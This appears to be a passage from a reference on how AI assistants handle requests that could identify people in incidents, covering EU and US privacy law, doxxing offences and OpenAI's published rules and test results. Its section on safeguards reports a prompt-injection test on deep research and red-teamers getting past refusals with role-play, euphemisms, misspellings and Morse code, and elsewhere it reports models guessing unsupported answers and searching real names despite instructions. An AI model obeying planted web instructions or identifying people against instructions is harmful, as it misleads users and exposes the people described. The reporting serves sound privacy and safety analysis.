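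If a local paper reports that a 34-year-old hospital employee was hit on Main Street last Tuesday, and her brother's fundraiser is online, a searcher can connect the two in a few minutes. The description is therefore almost certainly personal data, and so is a user's message that repeats it. The agent that Thees and colleagues built was also quick and cheap, so a provider could hardly argue that identifying someone takes disproportionate effort. As searching takes less time and money, a description that was once legally anonymous can become personal data.

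An answer may identify the cyclist without naming her. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for consultation in July 2026. Under the draft, a person is identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others "in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently". The cyclist's job, age and street could be enough to distinguish her in this way.

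The draft also limits two arguments a provider might make. The first is that nobody has a reason to look for the cyclist. The board warns against relying on a lack of motive, because motives are hard to prove and may change, according to a law firm's commentary, Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*. The second is that the provider's terms forbid users to identify people. A legal prohibition can make identification unlikely enough for data to count as anonymous, but a contractual one carries less weight, according to another firm's summary, Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026).

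### Identifiable by whom?

The same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The leading case, EDPS v SRB, concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks. The SRB had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte, with the names replaced by codes. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's summary of its September 2025 ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data is not always personal data for everyone, because the coding may really prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the SRB still had to tell the commenters who would receive their comments, because that duty arose when it collected the data, when it knew who they were.

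A newspaper with the cyclist's name in its notes therefore holds personal data even if it prints only her age. The provider of a search-enabled assistant would find it hard to claim Deloitte's position, because the assistant has a built-in way to identify people. Turning off search would strengthen the claim, though some models in Wen and Li's tests named people from memory.

In OC v Commission (2024), the Court of Justice considered a description much like the one in the local paper. The EU's anti-fraud office had accused a researcher of grant fraud in a press release that left out her name but gave her sex, her nationality, her father's occupation, the size of the grant and the location of the institution that hosted the project. The Court held that these details could together identify her. The EDPB explains that the Court had to consider what journalists could find out, because press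 releases are meant for them and investigative journalists have better research skills than the average person.

A detailed answer that names no one can also be personal data if the person who receives it can tell who it describes. The European Law Blog (2024) discusses an earlier ruling in which the Court held that a vehicle identification number is personal data for a business that can link it to an owner, and indirectly for the manufacturer that supplies it, even if the manufacturer can't make the link. By the same reasoning, an assistant that describes the cyclist to one of her colleagues may be disclosing personal data even if it never found her name.

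### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposed wording, reproduced in National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person, and it would not become personal merely because a later recipient could. In a joint statement (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change, saying it went beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the concept. The National Law Review article gives a different interpretation from theirs of the Court's ruling in EDPS v SRB.

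The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It kept the existing definition and added a new Article 25a on when coded data is personal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Critics say the Council's text still narrows the definition. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports their view that identifiers such as user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR.

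None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the European Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council agreed its own, and that negotiations can begin only once Parliament has done so. Even the Commission's version would probably change little for the cyclist, because an assistant that can search the web can identify her itself. It would help a provider more if its assistant could not search the web and the user had to look her up.

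### Duties of the asker, the publisher and the provider

**The person asking** often has no duties under the GDPR, because Article 2(2)(c) exempts purely personal or household activity. A witness who looks up the cyclist's name to send flowers is probably exempt. The driver's angry friend may be exempt too if he keeps the name to himself, but he loses the exemption when he posts it online. In Case C-101/01 (2003), the Court of Justice held that a Swedish church volunteer's website describing her colleagues was not a household activity, because it published the information to an indefinite number of people. The exemption doesn't cover a claims handler, since she is working for an insurer.

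Someone who publishes a person's name may be able to rely on an exemption for journalism. Article 85 of the GDPR tells member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and to provide exemptions for journalistic purposes, so the details vary by country. The exemption isn't limited to professionals. In Case C-345/17 (2019), a man had filmed police officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube. The EU Court of Justice held that he could qualify if his sole purpose was to inform the public, but added that not everything people post online is journalism. A neighbour who reports that a junction is dangerous has a better claim to the exemption than one who posts a cyclist's name for revenge.

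**The provider** can have duties even when its user has none, because under Recital 18 the GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means for household activities. It needs a legal basis under Article 6. Because the cyclist has not consented, the provider will usually have to rely on legitimate interests and weigh them against hers. The Council's position would make this easier. According to The Paypers, it would presume that companies using or training AI products have an overriding legitimate interest, although people could still object in specific cases.

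An incident often involves more sensitive data as well. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, and in the Swedish case the Court treated a remark that a colleague had injured her foot as health data. The exception for data that the person has manifestly made public would cover the cyclist's own public post about her broken leg, but probably not her brother's post about it. Article 10 allows data about criminal convictions and offences to be processed only under official control or with specific legal authorisation, which matters if the user asks about the driver.

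Read literally, these two articles would stop a search engine from listing most crash reports. In Case C-136/17 (2019), the Court avoided that result by applying the prohibitions to a search engine only when someone asks it to remove a link. A provider could argue that its assistant should be treated the same way because it also finds pages that others wrote. Critics could reply that a search engine lists a page, whereas an assistant may write a new sentence that joins a name to an injury, sometimes from sources that never connected the two. It is unclear which argument European courts would accept.

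If the cyclist died, the GDPR no longer protects her, although it still protects her relatives. Recital 27 leaves the data of dead people to national law.

### When the answer is false

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A false statement about a real person is still personal data, so the duty can apply when an assistant wrongly connects someone with an incident.

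A pending complaint may show how far the duty extends. It concerns a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Euronews (2025) reports that the reply correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. These details made the invented crimes seem to be facts about him rather than a namesake.

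The Austrian privacy group noyb filed the complaint with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model to eliminate inaccurate results. The Irish regulator has since taken over as lead authority. In November 2026, noyb's case page (noyb, 2025) still listed the complaint as pending, with no entry after 30 June 2025.

Deleting one false output is easier than preventing the next, because a model composes each answer afresh and may repeat the falsehood in other words. The Norwegian man found the error by asking about himself, but if an assistant answers a stranger's description of an event by wrongly naming a woman as the cyclist, she may never learn of it.

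People have a clearer remedy against search engines. In Case C-460/20 (2022), the Court of Justice held that an operator must remove a link from results for someone's name if that person provides evidence that the page is manifestly inaccurate. They don't need to win a case against the publisher first, and they need only provide evidence that can reasonably be expected of them. The retired banker whom people accused of the Utah shooting could have met that standard by showing he was in Toronto.

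### Old incidents and the right to be forgotten

Google Spain (2014) concerned two notices that a Spanish newspaper published in 1998. They advertised the forced sale of a man's property to recover social security debts, and more than a decade later they still appeared in searches for his name. The Court of Justice held that Google was responsible for its own use of the data and could have to remove the links, even though the newspaper had published the notices lawfully. The court reasoned that searching for a name assembles scattered facts into a profile that would otherwise be very difficult to put together. The U.S. Supreme Court had made a similar point about criminal records in Reporters Committee.

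The Court said that, as a rule, the person's rights outweigh both the operator's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for the person's name. This can change if the person has a role in public life.

The legal remedy of removing a link from the search results for a person's name does little to stop others from identifying that person from a description of an event. The page stays online, and a search that describes the event can still find it. Someone who asks an assistant about a crash doesn't know the person's name, so they wouldn't run the search that the removal affects.

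The closest legal case to the cyclist's concerns a 1994 article in the Belgian newspaper Le Soir about a car crash that had killed two people and injured three. The article gave the full name of the driver, a doctor. Le Soir put it in its online archive in 2008, and a Belgian court ordered the paper to anonymise that version in 2013, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The publisher argued that the order violated his freedom of expression. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation, by 12 votes to 5 (Tomlinson, *Hurbain v Belgium*, 2023).

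The judgment sets out seven factors for deciding whether a publisher must alter an online archive. The last column applies them to the cyclist, assuming the local paper named her and she asks five years later for her name to be removed.

| Factor | The driver in Hurbain | The cyclist after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the archived information | A fatal crash that led to a conviction but drew little wider publicity | An injury, with no accusation against her |
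| Time since the events and publication | 16 years from the article to his first request | Five years |
| Present interest of the information | His name added nothing to the debate on road safety | The junction may still matter, but her name doesn't |
| Whether the person is well known, and their conduct since | A private individual who had not sought publicity | The same |
| Harm from continued availability | Patients and colleagues could easily find the crash | Depends on whether anyone has contacted or threatened her |
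| Accessibility of the archive | Free to read and easy to find by his name | Depends on the paper's website |
| Effect on press freedom | The paper kept the original text in its archive | The same, if the paper does so too |

The driver had served his sentence, and Belgian law had formally rehabilitated him in 2006. This counted in his favour because anyone could find the article by typing his name, so it worked like a second criminal record. The cyclist has no conviction, so she cannot rely on rehabilitation. Her case is stronger on the first factor because she did nothing wrong, but it is weaker on time, and she would need to show real harm. The Court gave the factors no fixed weights, so another court could reasonably decide either way.

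The Court also attached great importance to keeping press archives intact. Publishers don't have to review their archives unless someone makes a request, and any change must go no further than necessary. Ní Chinnéide (2023), in *Hurbain v Belgium*, argues that the outcome balances the competing interests fairly. Anonymising the article protects the driver both from a patient who types in his name and from someone who asks who caused the crash. Removing the article from searches on his name would have left the archive untouched, but it would have protected him only from the patient.

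The Belgian order applied to one publisher and one page. It did not cover copies elsewhere, or a model that had learned the name before the publisher removed it. A person in the driver's position would have to approach each search engine and AI provider separately.

### Doxxing offences

Data protection law mainly regulates organisations, whereas doxxing statutes are aimed at individuals. The three statutes below differ most in what a prosecutor must prove about the offender's state of mind.

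| | Netherlands | Hong Kong | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Criminal Code, Article 285d | Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, section 64(3A) and (3C) | Criminal Code, section 474.17C |
| In force since | January 2024 | October 2021 | December 2024 |
| Conduct | Obtaining, spreading or making available identifying data | Disclosing personal data without consent | Using a phone or internet service to publish or distribute personal data |
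| Intent or manner | With the aim of frightening someone, causing serious nuisance or seriously hindering their work | With intent to cause harm to the person or their family, or recklessly | In a way that reasonable people would regard as menacing or harassing |
| Longest prison sentence | Two years, more for some victims such as police officers | Two years, or five if harm results | Six years |

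None of the three provisions exempts information that is already public. Copying the cyclist's name from the newspaper into a post that urges people to "pay her a visit" could be an offence under any of them. Posting her name with a link to her fundraiser would normally be lawful. Hong Kong's provision defines harm to include harassment, threats, psychological harm and damage to property, and has a defence for lawful news activity in the public interest.

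The Dutch offence begins earliest, because the driver's friend could commit it by obtaining her name or address in order to frighten her, before he has told anyone. His conversation with an assistant might be the best evidence of his aim. In Hong Kong and Australia, he would have to disclose or distribute the information first.

These offences are hard to apply to a provider. The Dutch offence would not ordinarily cover a company that answers a neutral question, because the company has no aim of frightening anyone. Hong Kong's recklessness standard could apply more easily, for example if an assistant supplied an address after the user had made a threat. A prosecutor would still have to attribute both the disclosure and the recklessness to the company or someone in it, which is largely untested for AI systems.

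### True names in American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and its constitution strongly protects the publication of true information. In Florida Star v. B.J.F. (1989), a sheriff's department had left a report containing a rape victim's full name in its press room. Signs in the room said such names were not public, but a trainee reporter copied the report and the newspaper printed her name, against its own policy. The victim's mother then took calls from a man who threatened to rape her daughter again, and the victim moved house and sought police protection. A jury awarded the victim $100,000 under a Florida statute that barred the mass media from publishing the names of victims of sexual offences.

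The Supreme Court overturned the award. If a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, the state may punish publication only to serve an interest "of the highest order". The Court gave three reasons why Florida had not met this test:

- The government had released the name itself and could have guarded it better.
- The newspaper was liable automatically, whatever it knew and however widely known the name already was.
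- The statute applied only to mass media, so it did not cover someone who maliciously spread the name by other means.

The Court expressly declined to hold that publishing the truth is always protected, but a law against printing the cyclist's name from a police report would probably still fail, because a traffic victim has a weaker claim to secrecy than a rape victim. The law is less certain for an assistant's private answer, which may repeat a lawfully published report or may include a name that the assistant inferred and no official or newspaper released. Courts have yet to settle how far the First Amendment protects what a model writes. The ruling does not cover false names. A private individual falsely accused of a crime can sue for defamation, but usually must show at least negligence.

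Reporters Committee, decided in the same year, concerned access to government files. The Supreme Court held that the purpose of the Freedom of Information Act is to let citizens see what their government is doing, and that one private citizen's criminal record reveals little about that. It also held that the journalists' identity and reasons for wanting the file made no difference, because a record released to one person under the Act is open to anybody. The two rulings are compatible. An American agency may refuse to release the cyclist's name, but once it has let the name out, the state can rarely punish a newspaper for printing it.

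## What providers' rules say and how their assistants behave

Where the law allows an assistant to name the cyclist, the provider's own rules matter most. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules in some detail. Its Model Spec describes how its models should behave, its usage policies say what people may do with them, and its system cards report risks and test results for particular products.

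### The privacy rule in OpenAI's Model Spec

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to decline when a user asks for someone's private or sensitive information, even if it is already online. Whether information is private or sensitive depends partly on context. For public figures, the assistant should be able to give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. It should cite a source for personal data when it can.

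The rule has the highest level of authority in the Spec, called "root", so neither users nor the companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override it. An insurer could not switch it off for its claims handlers, but it could tell the model that the user is a claims handler working on the cyclist's claim. That might change the answer, because privacy depends partly on context.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with four requests.

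| What the user asks for | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| The phone number and email address of Toronto's mayor | Give the office contact details |
| The mayor's personal mobile number | Decline and offer the office details |
| Estate agents in a Texas town | List them with their contact details |
| Every employee of a company, with home addresses, phone numbers and credit card details | Decline the private details and suggest another way to approach the company |

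All four requests concern contact or account details, and none starts from an incident. The rule clearly covers the cyclist's home address, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant may give her name. One reason to give it is that a newspaper may have already printed it. OpenAI also marks a flat refusal as a mistake in three of the four examples. However, the rule applies even to information that is online, and a name linked to an injury reveals more than a name in a phone book. The case for withholding her name is stronger if the assistant had to work it out, because then no source had identified her as the cyclist.

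The example about employees comes closest to re-identification. In one response that OpenAI rejects, the assistant collects employees' names from professional networking sites, guesses their email addresses and tests which ones work, then looks up their homes on a property map. Each step uses information that is public or easy to guess. But the response combines so many steps that a reader can't tell whether collecting the names alone would have been acceptable.

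The rule also makes fewer distinctions than the press codes do. It separates public figures from other people, but it doesn't specify whether an injured adult should get more protection than a suspect, or a child more than either. A designer who wants those distinctions has to derive them from the word "context". Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI commits to safeguarding "individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI", which seems to cover the assistant's users more than the people they ask about.

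OpenAI has updated the Spec twice since then. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The notes mention no change to the privacy rule and no new example about an incident, although both updates included small edits that the notes don't list. The August change could still matter here, because a user who has the wrong day, or who asks whether the cyclist was "the woman who runs the bakery", may be relying on a false premise.

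OpenAI deliberately includes few examples in the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company keeps only the most informative ones and uses larger sets of tests for unusual situations. It compares the Spec to a written constitution, which also needs rulings on particular cases. The Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, so OpenAI may have a more specific, unpublished rule about people in incidents.

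### Stated intentions and pasted text

A separate root-level rule covers users who reveal an illicit purpose. In OpenAI's example, the assistant may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who asks only for that, but not for one who says he wants to buy enough explosives to build it. By the same reasoning, if the driver's friend writes that he wants to hurt the cyclist, the assistant should refuse even information that it would give to someone else, but this rule doesn't protect her if he never mentions that intent.

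Under the same rule, the assistant should never ask users about their intentions in order to decide whether to comply. In the example about the mayor, the assistant asks why the user wants to get in touch only after declining to give the mobile number, so that it can suggest an official channel. The assistant therefore has to decide whether the cyclist's name is private without asking who wants it. Asking would help little, since anyone can claim to be her sister. The witness with the flowers could still explain what they are for and learn how to reach her through the police or the hospital.

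The assistant has more freedom with text that the user supplies. In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers, and the assistant should produce it. OpenAI's reasoning is that the user already has the information, so rearranging it adds little risk. This exception has two limits that matter for incidents:

- The assistant may not fill in or infer missing parts of restricted material. It can summarise a pasted article that names the cyclist. If the article leaves out her name, the exception gives the assistant no permission to work it out.
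- The user has to supply the text itself. A link or a headline doesn't allow the assistant to fetch restricted material under this exception.

These limits distinguish repeating a name from finding one, but they don't protect someone whom the pasted text falsely accuses. For example, a user could paste a post that names the wrong police officer and ask for a summary. The Spec lists a more general form of this risk, the assistant "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person", which social media may then amplify. OpenAI's suggested remedies include avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions.

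OpenAI relies mostly on its usage policies to govern what users do with the model's answers. The Spec explains that many prohibited uses, such as scams, depend on what people do with a text, so OpenAI deals with them mainly through systems outside the model. If a user gets the cyclist's name with a neutral question and then posts it with a threat, the user may have broken the company's terms even if the model followed the Spec.

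| OpenAI's rule | The cyclist's name | Added details, such as her address | Misuse by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy rule | Unclear, depends on context | Barred | Not covered |
| Rule on illicit behaviour | Barred if the user reveals an illicit purpose | Barred if the user reveals an illicit purpose | Covered only if the user reveals it |
| Exception for supplied text | Allowed if the user's text contains it | Allowed if the user's text contains them | Left to other safeguards |
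| Usage policies | Cover what the user does with it | Cover what the user does with them | Covered |

### Safeguards in a search product

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. It describes the mosaic effect as a risk because deep research makes it easier to collect someone's address, interests, past activities and family relationships, and somebody could misuse the result.

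OpenAI associates this risk with queries about an individual. A request for a summary of last week's collisions doesn't seem to be about an individual, but the search may return the cyclist's name. A search for the cause of a particular crash could also return a name.

Before the launch, OpenAI revised its policies on personal data, created new training data and tests, and added a blocklist that works outside the model. It also monitors for abuse. The card doesn't say what is on the blocklist. If it lists websites, it could stop the assistant from opening pages that sell home addresses, but it probably wouldn't include the local newspaper. If it lists people's names, it can protect only people already on it, and nobody had a reason to add the cyclist before the collision.

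Monitoring has a similar weakness, because a single polite question about a collision contains little that looks suspicious. Monitoring is more likely to catch someone who asks about the same woman every day or looks up one injured person after another.

For dangerous content such as instructions for violence, the card also lists output classifiers and filters, which can check an answer after the model has written it, but it lists neither for privacy. At launch, the cyclist's protection therefore depended mainly on the model itself detecting the problem. OpenAI may have added further checks since February 2025.

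Besides the final answer, users see a second model's summary of deep research's reasoning. If the summary names someone whom the main model found but decided not to name, the user still learns the name. OpenAI ran its standard safety tests on the summarising model, but the personal-data scores in the card are only for deep research itself.

OpenAI also trained deep research to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages. In one test, hidden text was meant to make the model put a random location in its answer. The attack worked in 3.5 per cent of text-only attempts before the new safeguards and 0.5 per cent afterwards. This training makes it harder for a web page to control the model, but it doesn't teach the model to recognise false reports, such as the fake Fox account's accusation against the Canadian banker, which needed no instructions to mislead Grok.

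### What the privacy scores measure

OpenAI tested how well deep research followed its personal-data policies on 55 human-written prompts and 200 computer-generated ones. A score of 1 is perfect. The card compares the launched model with a version it calls "rails free", presumably one without some of the safeguards. The last two columns are estimates that assume each response was scored as either pass or fail.

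| Prompts | Number | Launched model | "Rails free" version | Failures, launched model | Failures, "rails free" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 55 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 2 | 17 |
| Generated | 200 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 4 | 44 |

On this reading, the safeguards reduced failures on the tested prompts from 61 to six, a large improvement. But the scores don't show how the model handles the request about the cyclist, because the card doesn't give the prompts or say how many contained a name. Suppose ten of the 55 handwritten prompts described an unnamed person and both failures were among them. The model would have failed a fifth of the prompts that resemble the cyclist request while scoring 0.96 overall.

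The scores also don't show whether the model disclosed too much or refused too much, since following the policy can mean withholding a home address or providing a mayor's office number. OpenAI measured over-refusal separately, using harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as a request to translate a sentence about building a bomb. Deep research scored 0.86 for avoiding unnecessary refusals, and the older GPT-4o scored 0.71. Those prompts aren't specifically about people, so they don't show whether deep research would refuse to explain what happened on Main Street.

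The 55 prompts are probably not a random sample of real requests, since OpenAI calls them "golden examples", a term developers use for carefully chosen test cases. Even if the sample were random, two failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 13 per cent.

People trying to get around refusals can also get past more of them than a fixed set of prompts does. OpenAI asked outside testers to attack the product in several areas, including privacy, and they got past some refusals with role-play, euphemisms, deliberate misspellings and Morse code. The card doesn't break these successes down by area. A user asking about the cyclist may not need any such trick, because they don't know her name and would naturally leave it out.

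### Giving an answer when the evidence is missing

Another test in the same card may be more informative about misidentification, although OpenAI used it to look for bias. The text contains enough information to answer some of the questions, and for the rest the correct choice is "Unknown".

| Model | Correct when the text gives the answer | Correct when the answer is "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 97% |
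| o1 | 93% | 96% |
| Deep research | 95% | 63% |

Deep research was the best of the three at questions with a findable answer but by far the worst at the rest, giving a specific answer to 37 per cent of the questions that the text did not answer. In the invented example of 1,000 collision requests, most of the wrong names came from requests with no findable answer, so this tendency would do the most damage on those requests.

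The card's text and table conflict on how many of these unsupported answers matched a stereotype, with one implying 34 per cent and the other 66 per cent. Even the lower figure amounts to about 13 per cent of all the open questions, whereas GPT-4o gave an unsupported answer of any kind to only 3 per cent. A model that guesses who committed an offence may therefore guess according to a stereotype. The 37 per cent isn't an estimate of how often deep research names the wrong cyclist, because the test used multiple-choice questions, while in a web search the model can keep looking for evidence.

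OpenAI also tested the model's knowledge of people with PersonQA, a set of questions covering 18 kinds of personal fact. Deep research answered 86 per cent correctly and gave false information in 13 per cent of cases, compared with 50 and 30 per cent for GPT-4o. Some of the apparent errors were correct answers missing from the test's data. For example, the model might list more of a well-known person's children than an outdated answer key did.

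OpenAI treats this result as evidence that the model makes fewer things up. The same improvement could harm someone a user is trying to find, because a model that is better at listing a famous person's children may also be better at finding the cyclist's children. Accuracy and privacy therefore need separate tests.

These results are from early 2025, when deep research used an early version of o3, which OpenAI scheduled for retirement from ChatGPT in August 2026. Search has improved since. OpenAI describes GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, as better at deep web research, "particularly for highly specific queries". A request that gives a street, a day and a role is such a query. In the same month, OpenAI updated another model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to give fuller answers from web searches, with fewer unnecessary dead ends and caveats. Most users will welcome that, but when an incident has no findable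 answer, the model should still report that it found none.

### How closely the models follow the Spec

OpenAI doesn't claim that its models already behave as the Spec describes. It usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of them, and gives several reasons they may fall short of it. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

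The last problem could easily affect the cyclist. If most privacy examples in training mention a name, phone number or address, a model may learn to be careful when it sees one. It would then do well on similar test prompts but miss a request that contains no such details. This would fit Ko and colleagues' place-and-time tests, in which GPT-5 refused only requests that specified a person.

The model also applies the rule with limited information. OpenAI points out that an assistant can use only the information in the current interaction, which rarely shows what the user will do with the answer. In a very long ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI cuts older material to make room, so the assistant may not have access to all of its earlier answers. An assistant that has already given the cyclist's age and neighbourhood may therefore have no record of doing so when the user asks where she works.

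OpenAI has a public test of how well its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 separate points. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using a short scoring guide. The response passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

| Model | Responses that followed the Spec |
|---|---|
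| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models do better than GPT-4o, partly because OpenAI has changed the Spec since it trained the older ones. GPT-5 Thinking has the highest score, but it is also the grader and may overrate answers in its own style. Guo and Wolfe checked the scoring guides against human judgements of sample responses, which reduces that risk but doesn't rule it out.

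These percentages cover the whole Spec, including tone and formatting, and weight every prompt equally, however serious a failure would be. With 596 prompts for 225 points, each point gets fewer than three on average. The privacy rule can therefore account for only a small part of the total, so a model's score could show no visible change even if it named every injured cyclist.

The test also covers only text conversations. Guo and Wolfe plan to add agentic settings, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, and those matter most here. The prompts are simple everyday ones, with no attempts to trick the model. A model that declines to identify the cyclist in such a conversation may behave differently once it has searched the web and found a page that names her.

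In Wen and Li's experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting identified nearly half of the interviewees when asked to, but named nobody when told not to. This doesn't prove that it broke the Spec, because the interviewees had put their names and web pages online themselves, and some of them may count as public figures. But the privacy rule evidently didn't stop the model from working out who someone was from a description, so a developer who wants the cyclist to remain unnamed can't assume that the provider's general rule will be enough.

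## Limiting the search, wording the answer and testing the result

A developer who wants the cyclist to stay unnamed can add protection before the assistant searches and before it answers. Protection before the search is more reliable because once her name is in the search results, the developer depends on the model to keep it out of the answer.

### Before the search

The assistant can search for the incident but not the person, ask what the user needs, or answer without searching.

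**Searching for the incident.** The assistant looks for reports of the collision, reads enough to establish what happened, and stops. If a report gives the cyclist's name, age or employer, the assistant doesn't use those details to search again. Most users get what they need this way, and the assistant can correct someone who has the wrong day. The drawback is retrieval exposure, because the first report may name her.

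Instructing the model not to identify anyone only partly solves this. In Wen and Li's tests, the instruction reduced the share of runs in which the right name appeared in the search results from 77 to 44 per cent. One model searched eight times despite the instruction, used the person's real name in two of the searches, received eight pages that named them, and then gave an empty answer. Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people with the instruction than without it.

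A developer can also build the limit into the software around the model. A program could block any follow-up search that contains a personal detail from an earlier result. Or a second model could read the pages and pass on only facts about the collision, so that the model writing the answer never receives the name. Using a second model makes each answer slower and more expensive, and it will sometimes remove a name the user should get, such as a police spokesman's.

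Before searching, the assistant can ask a short question to find out what kind of help the user needs. Asking at this point exposes nobody. The reply should only change what help the assistant offers. If it could get the assistant to name the cyclist, a harasser would soon learn what to say. Used this way, the question also seems compatible with OpenAI's rule against asking about intentions in order to decide whether to comply. However, asking delays help, which matters to a frightened relative, and it only irritates a user whose request was already clear.

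**Answering without a search** suits requests that can't be fully answered without revealing private information, such as the cyclist's home address or the identity of a victim of a sexual offence. The assistant retrieves nothing, although it may still remember a name from an older incident. However, it relies on the user's account of the event, so it can't discover that the collision happened on another day or that a current police appeal names "the missing cyclist".

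An assistant can first rule out searching if only private facts would satisfy the request. If the request could mean very different things, it can ask the user which one they mean. Otherwise, it can search for the incident.

### After the search

| Answer | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the incident without the name | Meets most needs, including questions about cause and safety | Details or links may still identify the person |
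| Repeat a name that a reliable source states, with the source and nothing added | Helps users hold officials to account and check the claim | The source may be wrong, and a harasser gets the same answer |
| Point to the police, hospital, insurer or a newsroom | Staff there can check who is asking | Slow, and sometimes nobody replies |
| Decline | Safest for an address or a child's identity | Leaves harmless needs unmet, and the user may turn to a worse source |

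An assistant can combine these, for example by describing the collision and giving the number of the police press office. *Say Something Else* (2026) treats privacy as a matter of information sufficiency, in which an agent gives the recipient enough information for the purpose and discloses as little else as possible. By this standard, a resident who asks about the junction needs the time and cause of the collision, but not the cyclist's age.

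The wording of a refusal can reveal what the assistant found. If it says "I found her name but can't share it", the user learns that a search will succeed, and if it says "I found nothing" after finding the name, it is lying. "I don't identify people hurt in accidents" is true whether or not it found the name. Declining can also confirm a user's guess, if the assistant answers "no" to wrong names and declines only when the name is right. It therefore has to decline whether the guess is right or wrong, which leaves some false rumours uncorrected. A designer could make an exception when the police have publicly cleared someone, because repeating that statement helps the person it names.

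Links are harder to handle. If the assistant withholds the cyclist's name but links to a newspaper story with her name in the headline, the user can find it in one click. A police notice or council page may support the same facts without naming her. If the newspaper is the only source, the designer has to choose between an answer the user can't check and one that leads to her name. Like the name itself, a link becomes harder to justify as the years pass.

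### Why leaving out the name is not enough

Wen and Li found that models often still describe a person whose name they withhold. The EDPB's draft and the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, both say that a person can be identifiable without a name. The ICO is reviewing this guidance after a 2025 change in the law.

The earlier figures for the invented town of 60,000 people show how much difference each detail makes.

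| What the answer adds about the cyclist | Women who fit |
|---|---|
| She is 34, lives in the north and works at the hospital | about 2 |
| She is in her thirties, lives in the north and works at the hospital | about 19 |
| She is 34 and lives in the north | about 38 |
| She is in her thirties | 3,750 |
| Nothing except that she is a woman | 30,000 |

Replacing an exact detail with a vaguer one is called generalisation. The ICO connects it with k-anonymity, which requires each record to share its details with at least *k* − 1 others. The user also knows about the collision, and only one of the 3,750 women was in it, so "in her thirties" protects her much less than that measure would indicate. Her age and workplace still matter because they also appear on pages that give her name, such as the hospital's staff list.

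American rules for medical records are meant to make the event vague. Under the Safe Harbor method set out by HHS, the US health department, an organisation that releases records must remove names, nearly all places smaller than a state, every part of a date except the year, and many other identifiers. For the cyclist, this would leave "a driver hit a woman in this state this year", which would not help anyone asking about Main Street. Even removing all of that can fail to make a record anonymous. In one of HHS's examples, a patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once and the press reported it. A hospital that knew about the coverage could not treat her record as anonymous.

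An assistant can control only what it adds to the user's description of an event. A sensible default is to give only the person's role, and to add the severity of their injuries only if the question depends on it. Some people will recognise the cyclist anyway. The ICO gives the example of someone who realises that a marker on a crime map refers to an incident involving a relative.

### Six requests about the same collision

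The six answers below are this reference's own, and no provider has endorsed them. They are for an assistant that anonymous members of the public can use. Suppose the local paper named the cyclist the next day, and the police have appealed for witnesses but charged nobody. The user's stated role affects what help the assistant offers, but not whether it names the cyclist. Where an answer mentions contact details, the assistant would copy them from an official page.

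**A resident asks whether Main Street is safe for cycling after last week's crash.**

> A driver hit a cyclist on Main Street on Tuesday evening, and the police haven't given a cause. That street has had three collisions involving cyclists in the past year. You can ask the council whether it plans any changes.

The safety of the street doesn't depend on who the cyclist was, so the assistant searches for the incident and leaves out her identity. Designers could reasonably disagree about whether to include her injuries, because their severity matters to road safety but is also a fact about her health.

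**A man writes that his sister cycles home along Main Street and isn't answering her phone. He asks whether she was the cyclist.**

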